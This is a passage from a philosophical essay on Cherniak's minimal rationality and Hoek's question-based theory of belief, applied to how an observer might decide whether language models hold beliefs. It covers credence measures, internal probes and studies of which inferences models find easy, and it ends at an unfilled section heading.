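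Ideal rationality looks like an idealization of this more damaging kind. Hoek, in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, points out that buying a calculator only makes sense if you are not ideally rational, and that an ideally rational person would know how to solve a Rubik's cube as soon as she saw it scrambled. A theory of such a person leaves out searching one's memory and deciding what to think about next, so we cannot correct it by making a small adjustment to either. Cherniak thinks that in many situations, comparing ideal rationality with actual people is less like comparing ideal gases with actual ones than like comparing gases with phlogiston, a substance that chemists once wrongly thought burning things gave off.

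This is also a problem for Dennett, even though he does not require believers to be ideally rational. His observers start from the ideal and adjust for the ways believers fall short of it. To make those adjustments, they would need a theory of memory and reasoning, which the ideal does not include.

### What each standard requires below the dam

Suppose a woman believes that if it rains, the dam above her house will break. She also believes that it is raining and that she will drown if the dam breaks while she is at home, and she wants to live. Cherniak uses roughly this case to explain the minimal inference condition, but it also shows how the other standards differ. To separate the more demanding ones, suppose too that she wants to warn ten villages by the shortest route and knows the length of every road between them. From most to least demanding, the standards are:

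| Standard | What she has to infer |
|---|---|
| Deductive closure | Everything that follows from her beliefs. This includes the conclusion that the dam will break, but also that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, along with every logical truth she has the language to express. |
| Ideal inference condition | Everything useful that follows, including the shortest route through the villages, which she could visit in more than 3.6 million different orders. |
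| Pragmatic rationality | Everything useful that it is feasible for her to infer, such as that the dam will break and that she had better leave. |
| Minimal inference condition | Some of these useful, feasible conclusions. |
| Assent theory | Nothing. She only has to say "yes" when someone asks whether it is raining. |

Cherniak calls the standard that a believer must meet to be beyond criticism "pragmatic rationality". If the woman fails to see that she is in danger when she has time to, she has made a mistake that a neighbour could reasonably point out. But nobody could criticise her for failing to compare 3.6 million routes before the water arrived.

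The minimal condition does not require her to conclude that the dam will break. She might stay in bed and still believe both that it is raining and that rain will break the dam, just as the mathematician believed *p* before combining it with *if p then q*. Cherniak's point is about someone who makes no useful inferences at all, who would never conclude that the dam will break, however obvious and important this was, and who would run for the hills only on a whim. To tell the two apart, we would have to look at what else the woman does. If she brings in the washing when it rains and keeps her children away from the river, one failure to see the danger is weak evidence that she has no beliefs about rain or dams.

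### Why acting at random is not enough

A creature can easily do *some* appropriate things by accident. Suppose a creature below the dam chooses at random each day among four actions: climbing the hill, staying where it is, walking towards the dam and swimming in the river. If we ascribe to it the beliefs above and a wish to live, only climbing the hill is appropriate. Each day it has a 0.75 chance of doing something else, so the chance that it climbs the hill at least once in twenty days is 1 − 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 99.7%.

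We could equally ascribe to it an overriding wish to swim, or to see the dam up close. There is about a 98.7% chance that it will do all four things at least once in the twenty days, so its behaviour would very probably include something appropriate whichever of the four we supposed it wanted to do. Ascribing any of these desires to it would therefore not help us predict what it will do next.

This is why Cherniak adds negative rationality, the requirement that an agent not attempt too many inappropriate actions. The random creature fails it because, on average, it does the wrong thing on fifteen of the twenty days. Cherniak adds a similar requirement to the inference condition. Without it, a machine that printed sentences at random would eventually meet the condition, because some of its sentences would follow usefully from whatever beliefs we ascribed to it, even though many others would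 be nonsense.

Cherniak doesn't say how many mistakes are too many. But his conditions also concern what an agent would do in other circumstances. This gives us another way to rule out the random creature, because it would have been just as likely to climb the hill in dry weather.

Very simple things are a different problem, since a thermostat hardly ever does anything inappropriate. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, says that a system must reach a "critical mass" before it can have any beliefs, so nobody could believe only that 2 + 2 = 4. This requirement would presumably exclude the thermostat and Dennett's ivy, although Cherniak does not say how large a system has to be.

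### What fixes the minimum

The minimal conditions predict very little by themselves. If we know only that the woman will do some of the things appropriate to her beliefs, we can't say whether she will leave the house. Cherniak rejects the assent theory because it has almost no predictive content, so his own account needs to predict more. He admits that his conditions allow only limited predictions until we add some psychology, such as theories of which inferences people find easy and how their memory works.

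Cherniak uses the same psychology to answer Dennett's challenge to justify any standard short of the ideal. He replies that the right standard depends on how the reasoner thinks. For ten-year-old girls, one of Dennett's examples, we would need to know what they can work out and remember. Similarly, what is feasible for a language model would depend on facts about the model.

A theory of feasible inferences ranks inferences by how hard they are for a given kind of reasoner. Most people can easily get from "if it rains, the dam will break" to "if the dam does not break, it is not raining". It takes more thought to get from "there is a guest such that, if she dances, everyone claps" to "if everyone dances, everyone claps". Both inferences are valid, but an observer who knows which is harder can expect people to make the easier one more often.

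The theory also affects how much failing to make an inference counts against having beliefs. Cherniak rejects Dennett's view that any irrationality weakens the grounds for ascribing beliefs. If an inference would take a human longer than the universe will last, failing to make it does not count against her at all, as long as she makes enough of the easier ones.

This also explains the difference between Stich's two engineers, no matter who judges them. Oscar's inference was not feasible because it depended on a theorem nobody had yet proved, whereas Otto only had to combine two things he already had in mind.

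Even so, psychology gives only part of what Dennett wanted. Psychologists can find out which inferences ten-year-olds usually make, but not how many of these a child could miss before we should conclude that she has no beliefs. It must also be possible for a creature to fail to make a feasible inference. If we call an inference infeasible whenever the creature does not make it, we can excuse every failure. We would need separate evidence of difficulty, such as how long the creature takes when it does make the inference, or whether it can make others of the same form.

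### Activated and stored beliefs

The difficulty of an inference also depends on whether the reasoner is thinking about its premises. Cherniak adopts a standard model from psychology in which memory has two parts. Short-term memory holds about six meaningful items, such as words, for less than half a minute unless the person repeats them. Long-term memory has no practical limit, and beliefs stored there can be recalled into short-term memory. In the simplest version of the model, a belief can serve as a premise or affect what someone does only while it is activated, or in short-term memory.

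Suppose a man playing the trumpet is thinking both that he is playing it and that his landlord will be angry if he does. It would be very strange if he did not conclude that his landlord will be angry. Missing that conclusion would be much less strange if he had not thought about the landlord for weeks. Cherniak therefore sets a stricter minimal inference condition for activated beliefs, which a person is currently thinking about, than for beliefs stored in memory.

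In another of Cherniak's examples, Jones proves that *a* = *b* early in a long derivation and that *b* = *c* later on. He would agree to either if asked. But when he wonders whether *a* = *c*, he cannot work it out, because he isn't thinking of the two results together. This failure is easy to understand. But if we reminded Jones of both results and he still could not see that *a* = *c*, we would start to wonder whether he was being sincere or had understood the question.

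Smith's mistake is more dangerous. He holds a lit match near the opening of a petrol tank to see whether it is empty, though he knows that flames ignite petrol and that his match has a flame. It is simpler to say that he believed both things all along and failed to think of them together than to say that he lost one of the beliefs for a moment. People often act on a belief, neglect it and then act on it again, and if neglecting a belief meant losing it, we would have to say that they kept changing their minds. Cherniak suggests that Smith had stored what he knew about flames and petrol with other ways of starting fires, but thought of the match only as a source of light.

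Cherniak argues that the stricter standard for activated beliefs applies to any creature whose memory is divided into active and stored beliefs, not just to humans. Stored beliefs cannot interact, so conflicts build up among them and useful conclusions go unnoticed. People can correct this only while some of the beliefs are active. If they reasoned no better with active beliefs than with stored ones, the whole set would eventually fall below the minimum. Cherniak says it is easy to imagine agents whose memory is not divided this way.

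Some experimental evidence supports the effect of activation. The psychologist W. J. McGuire reported a "Socratic effect", in which people's beliefs on related subjects become more consistent after someone merely asks them to state those beliefs. Without such evidence, the explanation could become circular. Cherniak says that when someone misses an obvious inference, we usually reconsider whether the premises were activated before we accept that she failed to draw it. If the missed inference were our only evidence that the premises weren't activated, we could never show that anyone had failed the stricter standard. But we can also ask her to repeat both premises, as we did with Jones, and see whether she draws the conclusion.

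### Why a good memory leads to contradictions

Microbiologists knew for at least a decade before the discovery of penicillin that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means the bacteria are not growing there. Yet they did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria growing. Cherniak thinks they had filed the spots under laboratory nuisances and the growth of bacteria under theory, so they did not think of the two together.

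He calls this division of memory compartmentalization and argues that any mind like ours needs it. We have too many stored beliefs to search them all for every decision, and if we recalled them at random, we would hardly ever find the right ones in time. So we have to keep related beliefs together and search only the group that seems relevant. This is much faster, but sometimes the belief we need is in another group. We may also hold two contradictory beliefs for years if they are in different groups and nothing brings them both to mind.

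With too little compartmentalization, a search of memory has to cover too much. With too many small, sealed compartments, the beliefs stop working together as one system. If there are only a few large compartments, each guiding a person in different situations, we may feel that we are dealing with more than one person. Each compartment must also group beliefs that the agent is likely to need together. A memory that stored the danger of fire with beliefs about poetry would not help an agent near a petrol tank. Within these limits, Cherniak concludes, "Global rationality requires some local irrationality."

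Cherniak applies this to the preface paradox. A sensible person believes that at least some of her beliefs are false, and she is almost certainly right. But once she adds this belief to the others, they cannot all be true. If she had only two beliefs and said that one of them was false, she would sound absurd. Her memory is vast and divided, however, so her beliefs are very probably inconsistent already, and accepting one more that is likely to be true does little harm. Cherniak thinks she should accept it, even though an ideally consistent agent could not.

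### A vague standard with no compulsory inferences

Cherniak accepts that his standard is vague. He treats belief as a cluster concept: many inferences count towards having a belief, and a believer can lack some of them but not all. We can therefore be confident about clear cases but unsure about those in the middle.

He also thinks vagueness is useful because observers have limited time too. If a heavy man is about to sit on an antique chair, we can warn him that it is fragile without measuring how much weight it can bear, which would take too long. Similarly, we can often tell that someone is rational enough to flee a flood without knowing exactly how rational she is. This is a good defence of vagueness for everyday prediction, but it helps less when we need to decide whether something is an agent and the evidence makes it a borderline case.

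Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* leaves open whether there are any inferences, such as modus ponens, that every believer must be able to make. His *Feasible Inferences* (1981) argues that there seem to be none. An agent must be able to make some inferences, but it need not be able to make any particular one, even one that humans find obvious. So finding a single easy inference that a creature never makes would not show that it lacks beliefs. Dennett's observer would treat a creature that uses modus ponens for hawks but not for berries as an exception to a general rule. Cherniak requires only that the creature make enough useful inferences overall, and has no general rule that every believer must follow.

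This flexibility means that two creatures might each make enough inferences from the belief that it is raining to qualify as having it, but have none of those inferences in common. One might infer only that it should bring in the washing, and the other only that the river will rise. If we ascribe beliefs largely because of the inferences a creature makes, it isn't obvious why we should ascribe the same belief to both.

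### Beliefs as answers to questions

Hoek thinks accounts that treat beliefs as sentences, including Cherniak's, give us no principled way to decide which inferences are so easy that every minimally rational person makes them. If we include the inference from "*p* and *q*" to "*p*", for example, we still have no reason to include or exclude the one from "*p* or *q*" to "*q* or *p*". These accounts also have trouble explaining why someone who believes that it is 8:30 pm clearly also believes that it is evening, because no simple rule about the form of the sentences takes her from one to the other.

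Hoek holds that a belief is always an answer to a question. He represents a question *Q* as a division of all the ways the world could be, with one cell for each complete answer. "What month is it?" has twelve cells, and "What date is it?" has many more. A belief is a pair ⟨*Q*, *A*⟩, where *A* is the set of cells that the believer has not ruled out. A question is part of a larger one if we have to settle it to answer the larger one completely. For example, we have to settle the month to give the date.

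He then defines minimal rationality at a given time by two conditions:

1. For every part of a question on which the agent has beliefs, she believes all and only the answers to that part that follow from her beliefs about the whole.
2. She does not have a belief that rules out every possibility.

So someone who believes it is 13 March must also believe it is March. But King William III could believe that England would avoid war with France without believing that it would avoid *nuclear* war with France, because nobody in his time could raise the question of nuclear war.

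Hoek also uses questions to separate blatant inconsistencies from those a minimally rational person can have. Such a person cannot believe both that Jill and Jack are over 21 and that Jane and Jill are under 18, because these beliefs give conflicting answers to the question of how old Jill is. But the person can believe that Hob is taller than Nob, that Nob is taller than Cob and that Cob is taller than Hob. These three beliefs cannot all be true, but any two of them overlap only on one person's height, and they do not conflict about that.

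He prefers this to explaining inconsistency by dividing the mind into separate fragments. If someone could believe *p* in one fragment and *not p* in another, we could not infer from any of her beliefs that she lacked the opposite one. This objection is stronger against sealed fragments than against Cherniak's compartments, which only make someone less likely to recall two beliefs together. Cherniak's minimum also limits how many contradictions her beliefs can contain.

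Questions also help to explain why some inferences are hard. Suppose Jack is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George. Jack is unmarried and George is married. This is enough information to tell whether an unmarried person is looking at a married one, but in a survey by Toplak and Stanovich that Hoek discusses, 86% of people thought it was not. To see that it is enough, people only have to ask whether Kate is married, even though they cannot find out. If she is, then Jack is an unmarried person looking at a married one. If she is not, then she is an unmarried person looking at George, who is married.

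Here the difficulty is knowing which question to ask. Someone may also, like King William, lack the concepts to ask it, or may not be able to hold the answer to a large question in mind. A visitor may know several short routes through a city without being able to combine them into a map, and London taxi drivers train for three or four years to learn to do this. Hoek proves that a minimally rational agent with a view on every question would be ideally rational, so in his theory the limits on people's reasoning come from limits on the questions they have considered.

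Hoek's boundary is sharper than Cherniak's but more demanding. Suppose that "if it rains, the dam will break" means only that either it will not rain or the dam will break. The woman below the dam then has a belief about the question "Is it raining, and will the dam break?" Her belief that it is raining answers part of that question. By Hoek's conditions, she already believes that the dam will break, without further reasoning. Hoek recognises this and lists modus ponens for such conditionals among the principles his theory supports. Cherniak allows that she may have stored the two beliefs in different places and never put them together.

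Cherniak's description seems closer to how people are. People often remember a warning and notice the weather without connecting the two. Even Hoek's condition on parts has apparent exceptions, since someone who knows a telephone number by heart may have to recite it to find the fourth digit. Hoek claims only that ordinary people mostly meet his conditions, which allows for such lapses. But then someone can fail to meet his conditions and still have beliefs, so they cannot replace Cherniak's as a test of whether something has beliefs at all.

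## Applying the minimal standard to a language model

Before any answer can count for or against a language model under Cherniak's conditions, an observer has to decide which system she is judging, what counts as one of its beliefs, and which inferences should be easy for it. None of these questions is settled for language models. By contrast, a psychologist who tests a person's reasoning knows who her subject is, can usually take his sincere answers as evidence of what he believes, and has a fair idea of what people find easy.

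### Which system holds the beliefs

Suppose a user asks a model to play a Loch Ness tour guide who is convinced that the monster exists. She asks the guide whether there is a monster, and the model says yes. Later in the conversation, she tells the model to stop playing the guide and asks again, and it says no.

If we treat the whole conversation as the system, it has given opposite answers to one question. If we treat each character as a separate system, there is no contradiction, because the guide said yes and the model's usual assistant character said no. In the same way, an actor can confess to murder on stage and then tell the police he is innocent without contradicting himself.

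Suppose the assistant gives the two answers in separate conversations. The assistant has contradicted itself, even though neither conversation contains a contradiction. The table treats every answer as a belief of the system in question.

| Where the answers "yes" and "no" come from | Weights | Conversation | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guide and the assistant, in one conversation | Contradiction | Contradiction | No contradiction |
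| The assistant, in two conversations | Contradiction | No contradiction | Contradiction |

The weights are the least promising choice. They produce nothing without a context, so they cannot attempt any actions. Users can also make a model play almost anyone, so if the weights held every belief they could express, they would believe nearly everything and its opposite. The character is closer to what users think they are talking to, but an observer who can invent characters freely can explain away any contradiction by attributing the conflicting answers to different characters. To prevent this, the observer would have to identify the characters in advance, perhaps from the instructions in the context.

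For most purposes, the conversation is the best choice. It contains the premises, the instructions that serve as goals, and the model's responses to them. This choice also fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that a model's beliefs can shift as it reasons. The observer can still ignore the guide's answer, because the conversation includes an explicit request to pretend.

The choice also affects what counts as repairing an inconsistency. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a standard model starts every conversation in the same state and remembers nothing of earlier ones. Suppose a user shows the assistant its two answers about the monster and it withdraws one. This removes the inconsistency from the conversation, but the weights are unchanged, so the assistant may give both answers again tomorrow. The correction lasts only if a developer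 retrains the model or software adds a note of it to later contexts. Herrmann and Levinstein think it may be reasonable to expect some stability of belief within a conversation, but they hesitate to require it while training is changing the weights.

An experimenter who asks each rewording of a question in a new conversation is testing how consistently the weights produce the same answer. She has to put both answers in the same context to find out whether a contradiction goes uncorrected within a single conversation.

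### Why an answer is not yet a belief

The easiest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it and accept the answer. Cherniak rejects this approach, the assent theory, but thinks it may appeal to people because it makes a believer the final authority on his own beliefs.

Suppose a user tells a model that one of her dinner guests is allergic to peanuts and asks it to plan the meal. When she asks about the allergy, the model answers correctly, but it then suggests chicken satay with peanut sauce. One such mistake would be weak evidence that the model lacks the belief. But if the model never used the information except to answer questions about it, we would have no reason to say that it believed the guest was allergic.

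A language model's answers would still be evidence, but an observer needs to collect them carefully, because the model may output "yes" on one run and "no" on the next, or give no direct answer.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2025) proposes a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim. Philosophers call this strength a credence and express it as a number from 0 to 1. A model already assigns probabilities, but they are probabilities of which word comes next, not of whether a claim is true. The proposal, called the Minimal Assent Connection, derives credences from these next-word probabilities in four steps, illustrated here with invented numbers.

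1. Give the model the question "Is it the case that cats are mammals?" and find the probability that it continues with "yes". Suppose this is 0.60.
2. Add the probabilities of all the other ways of agreeing, such as "yeah", "indeed" and longer phrases. The total, *as*(*p*), is 0.72.
3. Add up the probabilities of all the ways of disagreeing. This total, *ds*(*p*), is 0.08. The remaining 0.20 belongs to responses that do neither, such as a refusal to discuss the matter.
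4. Ignore those other responses and find what share of the rest is agreement: *cr*(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*)) = 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90.

Without the last step, a model that often avoided a question would seem to doubt the answer. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that "yes" and "no" alone may give a good enough approximation in practice. They leave out phrases like "I am quite sure that", which report the model's own confidence, so that they can check such reports against the credence.

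The formula allows a model's credences to be incoherent. To find its credence that cats are *not* mammals, we have to ask it a separate question, and the answer might be 0.30. Together with its credence of 0.90 that cats are mammals, that would add up to 1.20, when the total should be 1 because exactly one of the claims is true. A method that automatically set the second credence to 0.10 would hide this incoherence.

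Hofweber and colleagues say they are measuring only "revealed belief", so the method fails for a model that can lie. The result also depends on when we ask, because a model that writes out its reasoning first may end up much more or less likely to say "yes" than it was when it read the question. The measure is still a refined form of assent. In the dinner example, a model could have a credence of 0.99 that the guest is allergic and still recommend satay every time.

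### Which models ought to be coherent

We can apply the formula to any model, whether or not it has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that some models have none, because a belief is something that ought to be true. If a man falsely believes that he is the head chef of a French restaurant, his belief is defective even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen, but the falsehood would not be a defect if he were only imagining it.

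A pre-trained model has learned only to predict text, so its internal states serve that purpose. They may represent the world accurately, but a simpler, false representation would serve equally well if it led to equally good predictions. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that these states are not beliefs, even if they represent the world. They call such a model *arational*. Like a toaster, it cannot violate the norms of rationality because they don't apply to it.

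If people reward a model for truthful answers during further training, its internal states acquire the function of being true and can become beliefs. The same may apply to a model that receives camera input, or one whose developers chose its training text because it was true. Since contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, a model whose states have this function ought to avoid them.

Hofweber and colleagues argue, following the philosopher James Joyce, that a model's credences should also obey the laws of probability. One example is the model with a credence of 0.9 that cats are mammals and 0.3 that they are not. The inaccuracy of these credences is the sum of their squared distances from the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. That sum is 0.10 if cats are mammals and 1.30 if they are not. Credences of 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 1, would score 0.08 and 1.28, so they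 are more accurate either way. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that are more accurate whatever the truth is, so a model that aims at truth should not have credences that break these laws.

On this view, a model trained to be truthful is open to criticism when it contradicts itself. But it is hard to tell why it does so, since it first learned from a huge amount of text full of contradictions and may contradict itself because it learned that text well. In related work, Hofweber and colleagues trained a new model on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control, and the model's probabilities seemed to track how incoherent the text was. They take this mostly as a sign that rational norms have some effect on models, though a model that had simply learned its text would show the same pattern.

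These norms belong to the critical use of "rational", so they do not replace Cherniak's conditions for having beliefs at all. His conditions also do not depend on what a system is for. If two models had identical weights, one because its developers trained it for truth and the other by luck, they would behave identically, so both would meet his conditions or neither would. Deriving a standard of correctness from a training process also raises a problem. Natural selection favours creatures that reproduce, and if that settled what our internal states were supposed to do, human beliefs would not aim at truth either.

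### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that a model's behaviour is enough to reveal stable beliefs. An experimenter can learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely by asking them to pick one and paying them a dollar if it happens. A model cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. But the experimenter can see every number the model computes, and change any of them to see what happens. She can also train a *probe*, a separate program that uses some of these numbers to estimate whether the model treats a sentence as true.

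Levinstein and Herrmann set four requirements for counting what a probe finds as a belief, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees. The first is *accuracy* on subjects where the model ought to know the answers. Accuracy alone is not enough. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts, but only 40–60% of the time after Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had apparently picked up something other than truth that coincided with it in the original sentences.

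*Coherence* requires, for example, that "Paris is in France and Proust was French" gets the same result when its halves are swapped. But a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent. *Uniformity* means that the same way of reading the model's internal states works for cities, numbers and every other subject. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that a model represented truth differently in positive and negative statements about cities.

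Finally, *use* requires the model's output to depend on the representation. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If an experimenter alters its internal state so that it treats "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, and the model then recommends holding a newspaper overhead, the original recommendation probably relied on that belief.

Use is the closest of the four requirements to Cherniak's standard because it connects beliefs to action. Without it, we would return to a version of the assent theory that Bertrand Russell once held, on which believing something means having it come to mind with a feeling of assent. An internal mark for "true" that never affected what a model did would be no better than a "yes" that never affected it either. The other requirements include conditions that Cherniak does not impose. He has no rule about how an agent must store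 its beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that uniformity mainly makes beliefs easier to find. They say that a model that tracked the truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense.

Herrmann and Levinstein's approach is more likely than the Minimal Assent Connection to catch a lie, but it needs access to the model's internal states and a working probe. An observer can also test from outside whether the model uses a piece of information. The user planning the dinner can change the guest's allergy from peanuts to shellfish, leave everything else alone and see whether the menu changes to match. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein thought that models did too little besides producing text for an observer to rely on their behaviour. When a model is connected to tools, an observer has many more chances to run tests like this.

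### Context and weights as two kinds of memory

Cherniak's distinction between activated and stored beliefs extends naturally to language models if we treat statements in the context as activated and whatever the model learned in training as stored. The guest's allergy is then activated, and the fact that satay sauce contains peanuts is stored. A model that suggests satay has failed to connect the two, much as Smith failed to connect his match with the petrol. Its mistake would be worse if the user had also listed the sauce's ingredients. Written reasoning fits the distinction too, because a model that writes out the ingredients before choosing a dish has moved a stored fact into the context.

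The comparison fails when the context is long. A person can think about only a few things at once, so any two beliefs she has in mind are easy to compare. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), models remember the earlier words of a text much better than people do. But a context can be as long as a book, and a model may not connect a sentence on the first page with one on the last. A statement in the context is therefore not necessarily activated in Cherniak's sense.

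Stored knowledge can also affect what a model writes without appearing in the context. For example, a model may leave satay off the menu because it is served with peanut sauce, but never mention the sauce. The context can also make stored knowledge easier to use. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to multiply numbers by 9/5 and add 32. GPT-4 did significantly better when they mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, although the context contained the full instructions either way. They suggest that the mention may have activated the relevant parts of the model, but an opening sentence with no useful information also helped.

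Cherniak's reason for holding activated beliefs to a stricter standard applies only partly to language models. People can correct a stored belief by bringing it to mind, but a model with fixed weights cannot correct its stored beliefs by reasoning. The argument does apply within a long conversation, where a model can notice and withdraw something it wrote earlier.

The stricter standard is safest when we first have the model repeat both premises, as we did with Jones.

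### What a language model finds easy

Even with both premises in view, some inferences are harder than others, and we need a separate theory of which ones are feasible for a language model. *Embers of Autoregression* (September 2023) offers a good candidate. McCoy and colleagues predict a system's abilities from the problem that shaped it, as a biologist might predict that birds that hide thousands of seeds will have good spatial memories. Language models learned mainly by predicting the next word of text from the internet, so they should do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is likely text, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task.

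Bayes' rule shows why. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). In decoding a cipher, only one output fits the input, so how common that output is in general should make no difference. But a model that is not certain which output fits will lean towards the more common one. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models actually carry out this calculation.)

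They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People on the internet use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and it is over 100 times more common there than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. From a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Some of GPT-4's other results were:

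| Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | 51% when the answer was an ordinary sentence | 13% when it was an unlikely string of words |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% when the answer was an ordinary sentence | 53% when it was an unlikely string of words |
| Translating into Pig Latin | 42% for the usual version | 23% for a rare version |
| Giving a public figure's birthday | 99% for people often mentioned online | 23% for people rarely mentioned |

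The last result is easy to understand, since nobody can work out a birthday from a name. We would not expect the others from a person. Someone who can move letters back 13 places can move them back 12, and it should not matter much whether the message makes sense.

Reasoning models are less sensitive to how likely a message is or how common a task is, but both can still affect their accuracy. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well on common and rare tasks until the researchers made them harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

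o1 made acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it generated far more text while reasoning about the second task. The amount of reasoning text is a measure of difficulty that does not depend on mistakes, like the time a person takes to answer.

Later work supports parts of the theory. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), the reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o on the Atbash cipher, which is related to the shift cipher but rarer in training text. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method in which models work out general instructions for a task, which improved their decoding most on the less common shifts. Models may therefore struggle partly because they do not apply the right method unless the context spells it out.

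The benefit of extra reasoning also varies from model to model. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on complex sentences describing plausible or implausible events. On the hardest questions about the most complex sentences, extra reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible ones. Claude gained more on implausible sentences, while Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on plausible ones. A scale of difficulty that fits one model may therefore not fit another.

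### Whose scale of difficulty?

An observer who judges a model on a human scale may be too harsh. She would treat a failure to shift letters by 12 places as a failure at a trivial task, like Otto's failure to leave the building. She may also be too generous, because tests designed for people mostly look for the mistakes that people make, as McCoy and colleagues point out. A model can pass them and still have weaknesses that nobody thought to check for.

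But if she builds a scale from the model's own failures, she can excuse all of them. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, finds the same problem in surprisal theory, which is roughly the claim that people find a word harder to read the less probable it is under some language model. Cotterell shows that we can construct a language model to fit almost any pattern of reading difficulty. The theory therefore rules out almost nothing unless we choose the language model for independent reasons, such as what we know about readers' memories. He compares this to "survival of the fittest", which is empty if "fittest" just means "most likely to survive and reproduce".

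One reply is that a scale of difficulty for models must predict *new* failures. *Embers of Autoregression* meets this requirement fairly well. McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions from how models learn, and they estimated how common each task was from samples of internet text, not from the models' mistakes. Some of the same patterns later appeared in o1, which did not exist when they made the predictions. Other independent measures may be possible. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a test in which a model guesses the shift behind a coded message that gives no real evidence for any shift. Its guesses should show which shifts it prefers in general, and an observer could use them to predict its errors on real messages.

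GPT-5.4 is a harder test of the theory. Stacked negations caused the most errors in Gu and Chen's study, which the theory can explain if they are rare in ordinary text. They presumably are, though someone would have to count them to be sure. But more reasoning made the model much less consistent on questions about "all" and "some", which the theory gave us no reason to expect.

Even if a scale predicted all of a model's failures, it would not excuse all of them. We can predict that a careless person will forget his keys without thinking that he was unable to remember them. Cherniak fully excuses a reasoner only when an inference is not feasible for it. If a model can decode a cipher with a shift of 12 when it reasons for longer, the task was feasible with that much reasoning, and the failure shows only what the model can do with less. Even if all its failures were excused, a model that never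 drew a useful conclusion would still fail the minimal inference condition.

### Playing the part of a believer

Some people object that a language model has no beliefs of its own and only plays the part of someone who does. On this view, the helpful assistant is as much a character as the Loch Ness guide, and neither character's statements express beliefs that anyone actually holds.

One reply is that playing a part without a script takes a lot of inference. An actor playing a doctor only has to learn his lines, but a model playing one has to work out what a doctor would say about symptoms that nobody has described to it before. On the formula that Smolin and Wilder take from Goldstein and Lederman, a system that acted like a rational believer predictably enough would be one.

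This is too hasty a conclusion about the guide, who also acts much like a believer. A novelist can work out what her detective would conclude without believing it herself. Her inferences are real, but they are about what the detective would think. However, she acts on other beliefs of her own, such as the belief that readers will want to know who committed the crime.

Herrmann and Levinstein's approach suggests how to look for something similar in a model. They note that true beliefs would make a model better at deceiving people if it wanted to deceive them, and more helpful if it were honest. So we could have a model play both the guide and a sceptical biologist, and check whether it uses the same internal representation of the truth about the monster to answer in both roles. If it did, the model would have a belief that did not belong to either character. If we found no such shared representation,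 we could say at most that each character had its own beliefs while the model was playing it.

### Predicting models from their design

Another objection is that we don't need to attribute beliefs to a language model to predict its behavior, because we know that it just predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein attribute a version of this to Murray Shanahan, who denied in 2022 that a basic language model really knows anything. They reply that we can't infer how a system achieves its goal from the goal alone. Natural selection favors only reproductive success, but tracking the truth helped our ancestors reproduce. Tracking the truth might similarly help a model predict text.

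*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) adds that next-word prediction produces every answer, but knowing this does not help us predict which answer a model will give. It also does not explain by itself why three models that all predict the next word behave differently in the same experiment. Similarly, knowing that a chess computer runs on electricity does not help anyone guess its next move.

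Neither reply succeeds against a more specific design-stance theory. McCoy and colleagues predicted, from facts about training, that GPT-4 would do worse when a decoded message was an unlikely sentence. An observer who assumed the model was rational and wanted to decode the message would not have expected this. Still, the design stance was not enough by itself. We can see the sentence about the apocalypse as an error only if we suppose that the model was set the task of decoding a message, and the theory mainly explains why it fell short.

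As Dennett allows, a good design-stance explanation does not rule out beliefs. The two kinds of theory compete only when they predict different things. The peanut allergy is a weak test, since a defender of the design stance can say that texts about peanut allergies rarely recommend satay. A better test would use an invented ingredient, which the training text could not have covered. The user could list the dishes that contain it and mention much later that a guest is allergic to it. An observer who thinks the model believes what the user told it will expect it to avoid those dishes, while word frequencies in its training text give no obvious reason to expect this.

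## Do language models draw the obvious consequences of what they accept?

To leave the invented ingredient off the menu, a model has to combine two statements in its context. Researchers have run many tests like this, and others in which a model learned the premises separately during training. Cherniak's standard is stricter when both premises are in the context, since those are the closest thing a model has to activated beliefs. Most of the tests are easier than his condition in one respect, because the experimenter asks for a particular conclusion and the model doesn't have to work out which inference would be useful.

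### Short deductions in the context

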